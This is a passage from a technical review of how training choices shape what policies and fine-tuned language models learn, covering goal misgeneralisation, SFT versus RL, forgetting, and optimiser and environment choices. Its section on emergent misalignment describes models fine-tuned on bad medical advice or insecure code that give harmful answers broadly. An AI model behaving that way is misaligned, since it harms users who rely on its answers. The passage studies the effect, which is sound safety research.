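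*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. Eleven of the network's channels tracked the cheese's position, and changing them could partly redirect the agent. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found channels later in the network that indicate whether to go up, down, left or right. These directions led to the cheese when it was inside the training region, but often to the top-right corner when it was outside. The network therefore seems to have learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and which one it heads for depends on the maze.

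## What bias does fine-tuning give to language models that act as policies?

A language model acts as a policy when it writes. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers often treat a whole response as one action, as Chu, Zhai and colleagues did in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Most controllers described so far learned their task from scratch, but fine-tuning a language model starts from weights already trained on huge amounts of text. The model's behaviour on inputs absent from fine-tuning depends on those pretrained weights as well as on the fine-tuning method.

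### What each method learns from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning on text. It takes a fixed set $D$ of prompts $x$ with demonstrated responses $y$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) samples responses from the model itself and scores them. For a prompt $x$, it follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

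where $A$ is the reward of a response compared with the average for that prompt. SFT makes someone else's responses more probable, whereas RL reweights the model's own, so its training data change as the policy changes.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can learn only from responses that the model already produces sometimes. If the model fails at a problem every time, the rewards don't vary and the gradient is zero. *Analyses of Policy Gradient for Language Model Finetuning and Optimal Control* (Razin, 2024) bounds the gradient for a prompt by a multiple of $s^{2/3}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward. A short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before RL can fix this. In one experiment, SFT on 1% of the labelled examples for 40% of the usual steps let RL reach about the same reward as a full round of SFT did.

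### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model had to give directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city. Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation.

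| Change at test time | Start (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The rows for new direction words give single-step accuracy, and getting one step right is easier than finishing a route. RL improved every score, though only slightly with new card values, while SFT lowered them all. But RL failed completely without the initial SFT, because the model's rambling answers produced no usable reward. RL also could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

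When the prompt never changes during training, a model that reads the card values in it and a model that always counts a king as 10 do equally well, so the training data doesn't determine which rule is learned. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, showed that SFT had mostly led to the second kind of rule. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with new names for the four moves at test time. They then built fake environments, in which the prompt announced the new names but only the old ones worked. Models that had failed the real test did nearly as well in the fake Sokoban environments as on their training task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but ignored the instructions.

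Varying the instructions during SFT largely removed the problem. When each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves, models handled unseen names well and failed in the fake environments. Harder puzzles also required demonstrations with written-out reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines.

Some other failures of SFT came from stopping too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere. Scores on several other tasks fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 44% to 63% on graduate-level science questions and from 38% to 55% on programming. Training on poor solutions instead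 cut the programming score to 20%. Smaller models gained little and mostly learned to write at length. Training on long reasoning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, even when their reasoning improved.

The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL typically trains on many responses per problem, while SFT often trains on one. In their experiments, RL on mathematics raised a model's average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem scored lower than RL. SFT on about 39,000 correct responses, as many as RL had used, came close to RL's score, and SFT on 138,000 responses, including the wrong ones, matched it. Training on a mixture of 90% responses from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model scored higher than RL.

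These results refute the general claim that SFT memorises, but they don't make RL unnecessary. The best mixture in Hou and colleagues' study came mostly from a model already trained with RL, and so did the written reasoning that Lin and colleagues used. SFT can evidently copy a solution that generalises well, but in these cases RL had helped to find it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that findings on combining the methods also conflict, and that bugs in a training framework caused some of the reported advantages over plain SFT followed by RL.

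### Staying close to the starting model

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL also trained on a single fixed rule, yet the model kept following new instructions. One explanation is that RL changes the starting model less. To measure the change, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $p$ favours outcomes that are rare under $q$. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Two policies can both be perfect and still be at very different distances from the start:

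| Policy | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Near solution | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Far solution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

SFT would end at the far solution if every demonstration used answer B. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy RL tends towards the near solution. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that sampling from the starting policy and keeping only the right answers gives the policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence, among those that are always right. In this example, dividing 0.4 and 0.1 by their sum gives that policy's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. A second theorem extends the result to policy gradient, under regularity conditions and for a convex family of policies.

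Ordinary gradient steps only approximate this result. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer and takes tiny steps on the expected reward. The score for A then rises faster than the score for B, because the model samples A more often. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, it gives A about 96% of the time and B about 3%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.76, compared with a minimum of 0.64 for that success rate and 2.23 for a policy that gives only B. The actor-critic update that Hu and colleagues analysed adds equal amounts to the scores of equally good actions, so it would keep the ratio of A to B at four to one and reach the exact minimum.

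Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, meaning lost performance on earlier tasks, rather than generalisation on the new task. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same level of new skill, RL without an explicit penalty on KL divergence preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT.

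To find out why, they built a small task in which a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. The network had also learned to classify clothing, which served as the earlier task. The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting of the clothing task with an $R^2$ of 0.96, whichever method they used. Measures of weight change reached at most 0.58. With language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71. The best predictor was $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, whereas the theorem concerns $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. In the small task, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ did nearly as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

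Two further experiments support their account. SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence forgot even less than RL, so forgetting depends more on the solution than on the algorithm that finds it. They also compared four objectives to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of using wrong answers as negative examples. An on-policy method without negative examples behaved like RL, and an offline method with them behaved like SFT.

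Later work has weakened the link between distance and forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two fine-tuned models had moved almost the same distance from their starting point, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and a model trained on-policy by a teacher retained 95%. That study measured distance differently, so it doesn't directly contradict the KL result. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. It compared students that learned from a teacher's probabilities on either their own responses or other responses. At the same learning rate, the on-policy students forgot more in nearly every comparison, and the learning rate had a larger effect than the source of the responses.

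KL divergence on the new task doesn't directly measure how much the model changes on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses KL divergence on text from the old task instead. A model could stay close to its original behavior on mathematics prompts and still change a great deal on medical ones. *RL's Razor* gives no mechanism that would rule this out, and it leaves open whether its result holds for the largest models.

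In a mathematical model from *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while RL can preserve it. This difference is not purely an implicit bias, because the model's RL objective has an explicit target that includes the old behaviour.

### When a habit overrides the context

On-policy training can also teach a policy to ignore its context. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, analyse this in a model small enough to solve. The policy sees one of two contexts, $z = (0.6, 0.4)$ or $z = (0.4, 0.6)$, and chooses action 1 or 2. Its reward is the corresponding entry of $z$, so action 1 is best in the first context and action 2 in the second. The first context appears with probability $\rho$. The policy chooses action 1 with probability

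$$\pi(1 \mid z) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ respond to the context. The biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ favour an action regardless of context. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the margins, the policy's preference for the best action in each context:

$$m_1 = 0.6w_1 - 0.4w_2 + b_1 - b_2, \qquad m_2 = -0.4w_1 + 0.6w_2 - b_1 + b_2$$

Under gradient flow on the expected reward, the biases change at the rate

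$$\frac{db_1}{dt} = -\frac{db_2}{dt} = 0.2\left[\rho\,\sigma'(m_1) - (1-\rho)\,\sigma'(m_2)\right]$$

If training is balanced ($\rho = 0.5$) and every parameter starts at zero, the margins stay equal and the two terms always cancel. The biases stay at zero, the weights grow together, and the policy learns to choose the right action in both contexts.

With $\rho = 0.8$, the first term is four times the second at the start. The table shows how fast each quantity changes at that moment.

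| Quantity | Balanced, $\rho = 0.5$ | Imbalanced, $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias $b_1$ | 0 | 0.03 |
| Margin in the first context | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| Margin in the second context | 0.001 | −0.074 |

The imbalanced policy quickly gets worse in the second context, and the biases cause most of the decline. The biases are an effective shortcut because the contexts differ by only 0.2 in each entry, so the weights must grow a lot before the policy can distinguish them.

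In theory the policy recovers. Chen and colleagues show that both margins grow without limit, while $b_1$ settles at $0.2\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, or about 0.28 when $\rho = 0.8$. But the equations imply that recovery at this $\rho$ takes trillions of units of training time. After 16,000 units, or 800,000 updates, the policy in their simulation still chose action 1 in both contexts. Slight weight decay makes the failure permanent. With a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, policies trained at $\rho \ge 0.7$ or $\rho \le 0.3$ settled into strongly favouring one action everywhere, while those trained at 0.4 or 0.6 remained nearly as good as the balanced policy in both contexts.

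Instructions that never change are the extreme case, since the policy can learn the task without using them. To avoid this when training an 8-billion-parameter language model on a grid game by RL, Chen and colleagues shuffled the meanings of the four move commands in each new environment, so no command was usually right. The model could write itself hints between tasks. Its success rate on the first task in an environment rose from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. The random move names in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban data had the same purpose, which suggests that variety in the instructions can matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL.

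### Narrow and general solutions to the same data

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that the training examples are themselves harmful. A model could fit examples of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad answers to everything.

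*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares the narrow and general solutions. Ordinary SFT on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the general solution, with the model giving bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other areas to the training data did not produce a useful narrow solution. The model became broadly misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data, and below that it learned neither behaviour well.

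The researchers trained the narrow solution by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on non-medical questions. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The researchers trained a narrow and a general solution in each of three forms: a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal activations at one layer, and two small adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32, which modify the weights of the same layer.

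They defined efficiency as reaching a low training loss with a small parameter norm. When they rescaled each solution to a range of sizes, the general one reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually at a smaller norm. For stability, they replaced the learned parameters $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

where $y$ is random noise perpendicular to $x$. The narrow solution deteriorated faster in all three forms. They also removed the KL penalty from a finished narrow solution and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters drifted back to the general solution.

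The general solution fits the medical data better, so the two solutions are not strictly tied. A likely reason, raised in the discussion of the post, is that a narrow model must first classify a question as medical or not. Suppose a bad answer has probability 0.9 when the model is in its harmful mode and 0.01 otherwise. A model that assigns a 95% probability to the question being medical gives that answer a probability of about 0.86, so its loss on the answer is 0.16 instead of 0.11. The post reports no direct test of this explanation. The comparison also used adapters at a single layer, and a larger change to the model might represent the narrow rule more accurately.

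The general solution had about twice the KL divergence from the original model, even on medical questions. SFT was thus biased towards a solution that was close to the original model in weights but far from it in behaviour, whereas *RL's Razor* measures closeness in behaviour. In linear regression, gradient descent likewise ends at the solution whose weights are closest to the starting weights.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset. None of the schedules improved behaviour on inputs outside the training data while keeping training loss similar or lower.

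### What comes from pretraining

Gradient descent can favour small changes to the weights, but pretraining determines which behaviours a small change can produce. For example, a general tendency to give harmful answers is easy to learn only if the model already represents harmful answers to different questions similarly.

The strongest evidence for this comes from predictions made before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07. In three of the four datasets,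 however, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on a single universal direction for bad behaviour. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar ways. Li and colleagues found such similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice, whose misalignment directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but not between models trained on medical advice and insecure code, where it was −0.04. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. "General" misalignment may therefore affect many kinds of prompts, but not all equally.

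*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic, such as from medical to financial advice, than to a new task on the same topic, such as from medical advice to medical summaries.

They also controlled pretraining, by training a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they labelled misaligned. After alignment training, they fine-tuned the model on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The change spread further for tasks that the model had learned well, and for a hard task it spread further when pretraining had contained more misaligned examples. This shows that pretraining data can affect how far the change spreads even when the fine-tuning is the same. The artificial answers had no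 harmful meaning, though, so the experiment can't explain why ordinary text leads models to group bad medical advice with other kinds of harm.

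## Can training be arranged to produce the wanted behaviour?

The training objective leaves some behaviour undecided, and a designer can influence that behaviour by changing the starting states, the environments, the optimiser, the initial weights or the penalties. Each of these methods requires some knowledge of deployment, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The choice of optimiser, for instance, clearly changes what some supervised models learn, but its effect on policies in unfamiliar situations is much less certain.

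### Choosing the starting states

Razin and colleagues expect that choosing better starting states for training could greatly improve extrapolation. In their linear problems, only one controller is optimal if the starting states span the state space. But each start may take a lot of work, for example if someone has to set up a robot by hand. With fewer starts, the system's own dynamics must move the state into the remaining directions during training.

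Suppose $B$ is the identity matrix, the controller starts at zero, and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before training, a run from $(1, 0)$ stays on the first axis. A run from $(1, 1)$ goes to $(1, 0.5)$ and then to $(1, 0.25)$, and these states span the plane.

For a start $x$ in $D$ dimensions, the general check is to write the first $D$ states of the untrained run side by side:

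$$\begin{pmatrix} x & Ax & A^2x & \cdots & A^{D-1}x \end{pmatrix}$$

The start passes if this matrix has rank $D$, and later states add no new directions. The horizon must be at least $D$, or the run ends too soon. In the earlier example of two rooms that exchange no heat, starting with both rooms equally cold passes only if they lose heat at different rates. If the rates are the same, no single start passes.

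A start that fails leaves some direction perpendicular to every state in the first run, and the first gradient step can't change the controller's response to states in that direction. When $A$ is symmetric, as in this example, and $B$ is the identity, no later step can either. In other systems, the controller may push the state in new directions as it learns. If the top-right entry of $A$ were 1 instead of 0, $(1, 0)$ would still fail the test, but the first gradient step would make the controller push the state slightly off the axis, because that lowers later costs. Strictly, then, the states visited over the whole of training must together span the space.

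Passing the test does not guarantee good extrapolation. With a horizon of 2 and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step almost finishes training on the start $(1, 1)$, which the controller then sends to $(-0.1, 0.175)$, but the error in the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)$, falls by only 13%. The earlier two-dimensional system in which exploration made extrapolation worse also passes. The test also gives only a yes or no, although exploration is a matter of degree. The start $(1, 0.01)$ passes, but the states that follow it point in almost the same direction, so the controller would learn very little about the second axis.

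To use the test, a designer needs to know $A$, at least approximately. It doesn't apply directly to neural controllers in nonlinear systems, where practical methods instead look for states that cause trouble. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, restart training from states in an expert's demonstrations. They give each state $i$ the weight

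$$w_i = \max\left(\frac{H - L_i}{H},\, \delta\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the latest episode from that state, and the small number $\delta$ keeps every state in use. With a limit of 500 steps, a state from which the policy fails after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one from which it lasts 400 steps gets 0.2. Similar states share part of each update.

The method was tested in a maze where a narrow passage runs between two lava pits. Its policy learned faster than those from two other methods that combine demonstrations with online training, even when those methods had 15 times as many demonstration steps. It also did better from a separate set of starting states. Learning was much slower when demonstration states were chosen uniformly, so it mattered which states the method favoured. A fixed weighting based on a random policy worked well early on, but the policy later became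 less robust, because the difficult states change as the policy learns. The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, and the evidence comes from a single maze.

A designer can also search for states where the controller fails. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), a verification program looks for states that violate the required conditions, and training then adds points near each violation. This repeats until the program finds no more violations, which proves that the controller satisfies the conditions throughout the chosen region. Within that region, the designer no longer depends on implicit bias. But the proof requires an accurate model of the system, and the region must contain the states that the controller will encounter.

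*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that without a good initial controller, counterexamples accumulate and training fails. Its method therefore starts by training a controller that almost works. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses gradient steps on the state to find violations, and adds a loss term meant to enlarge the verified region.

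Some failing states are more useful for retraining than others. *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (2020) tested a flock controller from 10,000 random starts and retrained it on only the first few states of each failed run, because a better controller would never reach the later ones.

### Choosing the environments

New starting states can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same behaviour in every training environment. Varying the coin's position solved this in CoinRun, but the designer had to know that position was the misleading cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied ways to search for informative levels that don't require the designer to specify which goals might be confused.

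Ordinary training maximises expected value over a fixed distribution $\Lambda$ of levels:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \Lambda}\left[V(\pi; \ell)\right]$$

Here $V(\pi; \ell)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$. The regret $G(\pi; \ell)$ is the difference between the best possible return in that level and the policy's return. Minimax expected regret asks for the policy that does best against the least favourable distribution:

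$$\min_\pi \max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \Lambda}\left[G(\pi; \ell)\right]$$

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, and the best possible return in every maze is 1. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. The table compares a mouse that always goes to the corner with a slightly clumsy mouse that seeks the cheese.

| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
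|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Seeks the cheese | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Expected value favours the first policy, and minimax regret favours the second.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return under any deployment distribution over the same levels. Their main result assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy could then play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.05 of that optimum has regret of at most 0.05 in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. If the policy can't fully observe the level, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy could avoid.

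Regret works better here than the worst-case return. If some mazes are unsolvable, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so both mice score the same on that objective. Unsolvable mazes cause no regret, so regret still depends on how each mouse does in the solvable ones.

In practice, a program called the adversary selects the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries in grid worlds. Prioritised level replay stores high-regret levels and trains the policy on them. ACCEL also makes small edits to those levels. The researchers tested each adversary with both an exact calculation of regret, which is possible in small grid worlds, and an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved in the level.

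On the corner task, ordinary training needed the goals to conflict in around 10% of levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three tasks at every nonzero share of conflicting levels tested, down to 0.001%. ACCEL could succeed even when the original distribution contained no such levels, if its edits could create them.

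The failures had two causes. First, level replay can only reuse levels it has already drawn, so it can't help when informative levels never appear. Second, estimated regret can be too low. In the task with keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a test level has three chests, but an agent that wastes time on keys has never opened more than one. Its best past return and its current return are both 1, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 2. The adversary then discards one of the levels the agent most needs to train on.

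*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Its method instead favours learnable levels, which the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This could miss the levels that matter for goal misgeneralisation, since an agent that always runs to the corner may never solve levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a regret estimate that identifies difficult levels better than earlier estimates. Combined with a new level generator, it outperformed existing methods, most clearly in large environments.

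Minimax regret does not require the designer to name the wrong goal in advance, but it does require training levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the intended goal is unclear in unusual situations, the adversary will find those situations and train the policy on a reward that may be wrong.

Theory for linear controllers has so far covered an easier kind of variation. In *Multitask LQG Control*, Toso, Fallah and colleagues (2026) train one controller on several noisy linear systems by averaging their policy gradients. They bound the difference between the controller's average cost on a validation set of systems and its average cost over the distribution those systems come from. Quadrupling the number of validation systems halves the bound. But the result assumes that the controller stabilises every system it might be used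 on, which is much of what a designer would want to establish. The more the systems differ, the further the shared controller may be from the best controller for each one.

### Choosing the optimiser

Muon, a recent optimiser for large models, changes the simplicity bias of gradient descent. It sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to about 1. If a gradient has a singular value of 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, gradient descent moves 400 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves about equally far in both.

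Dragutinović and colleagues compare gradient descent and Muon in linear networks. As in matrix factorisation, gradient descent from small starting weights learns the strongest patterns first, in a time proportional to $1/s$ for a pattern of strength $s$. A simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at the same rate and finishes each in a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. For patterns of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak pattern as the strong one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

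This difference affected which cue an image classifier relied on. In the earlier experiment on digits with an extra pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues also tested images where the two cues disagreed. In their main comparison, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was much brighter.

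Another task tested whether a network would learn a structure shared by several sources. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and seven output channels each had their own decoder. The correct mapping was the same for every pairing of source and channel, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network also gave correct outputs for the other 35 pairings. Its hidden layer had approximately rank four, the rank the task needs.

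They then trained a small transformer to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. Training included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards. The test used steps of 2 backwards, such as 7, 5, 3, 1. With SGD, the model handled these nearly as well as steps of 2 forwards, but with Muon it did badly. Changing the order of the training data didn't help Muon, but making different weights learn one after another did.

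Smaller batches can restore some of the missing bias because they make the gradient noisier, as *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows. For a single number, Muon's step is just the sign of the gradient, so gradients of 0.2 and 0.1 produce equal steps. If each gradient measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average steps are about 0.16 and 0.08. The model then learns the stronger pattern about twice as fast again. In the paper's experiments on vision and language models, smaller batches led to representations of lower effective rank.

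But noise may not be enough. Dragutinović and colleagues also used random batches in the task with 49 pairings, and simplified Muon still failed to generalise. Jacobs and Burkholz's theory assumes equally strong noise in every direction, and in shallow networks it predicts a weaker separation between patterns than they saw in experiments. Muon as used in practice also only approximates the version in most theory. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines how this approximation changes the implicit bias and when the idealised bias returns. The comparison with SGD also doesn't show how Muon compares with other optimisers. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) favours Muon over Adam.

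These results don't carry over directly to controllers. In the linear system that swaps two axes, Muon would help because it treats directions equally. Gradient descent stops once it has solved the training direction, leaving some error in the unseen one. Simplified Muon would reduce both errors at the same rate, so both would reach zero together and the controller would extrapolate perfectly. In the identity system, simplified Muon would do no better than gradient descent, because the gradient in the unseen direction is exactly zero.

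In experiments on language-model agents, Muon's advantage has come mostly from taking larger steps. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on simulated household tasks. With one training objective and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate late in training was 29.0% with AdamW and 54.6% with Muon. But Muon's updates were about 3.5 times as large, and this gain disappeared when the researchers matched the update sizes. With a 3-billion-parameter model, tuning AdamW's learning rate removed nearly all of the difference. The comparison measured how well and how quickly the agents learned, so it gives little evidence about which policy each optimiser favours when several fit the training tasks.

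A designer choosing an optimiser for its bias would need to know whether the wanted behaviour depends on the strongest pattern in the training data or on a weaker one. This is hard to know before deployment. In the digit experiment, the better optimiser changed with the brightness of a single pixel.

### Initial weights and penalties

A linear controller keeps its initial response in directions absent from training, so a designer with a rough model of the system can improve behaviour there by choosing a good initial controller. In the identity system, suppose $K$ starts at $-0.5\,I$ instead of zero, so the controller halves any state at each step. Training from $e_1$ perfects the response on that axis and leaves the response to $e_2$ unchanged. The squared error on $e_2$ is 0.25, compared with 1 from a zero start, and the state shrinks to the origin over repeated steps. A bad initial controller's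 faults in untrained directions would also remain after training.

The size of the initial weights is harder to use. Small starting weights lead to simple solutions in matrix factorisation and diagonal networks, but in control the starting weights also affect which states the system visits. In the pendulum experiment, for example, larger weights could have produced strong torques early in training and driven the pendulum elsewhere instead of letting it fall. Results about initial weight size from supervised learning may therefore not hold for policies.

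A policy's initial preferences also affect what it learns, because they affect the data it collects. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that must represent three features in two dimensions. It chooses between actions S and E, which require it to distinguish different pairs of features. When the agent's representation suits the action it takes, S earns 0 and E earns 0.5. But an agent that always chooses S learns to merge two features that it needs to distinguish only for E, and E then earns $-0.5$. S therefore looks like the better choice, although E would earn more if the representation were retrained for it.

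In this model, an agent that initially chooses E 30% of the time ends up never choosing it, while one that starts at 50% ends up always choosing it. Neural agents trained with PPO depended on their initial preference in a similar way. Training them from states they had neglected improved their return. In other environments, giving rare experience more weight and penalising overlap between features could also help. These remedies addressed poor performance on the training task, so their success is only indirect evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A designer who knows that a rarely used action will matter in deployment could use these remedies to keep that action in the training data.

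Explicit penalties can help or hurt, depending on what they pull the policy towards. Weight decay improved performance on new CoinRun levels, but in the linear control problem it pulls the controller towards doing nothing in unseen directions. If the designer has a safe initial controller, penalising the distance from it would avoid this problem. A penalty on actions can remove the ambiguity in some systems, and the DR3 penalty stabilises value estimates, but neither determines which of two goals a policy pursues.

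A designer may need to specify where a new behaviour should stop. To keep a language model's bad advice within medicine, researchers used a penalty that required them to choose this boundary in advance and supply prompts from beyond it.
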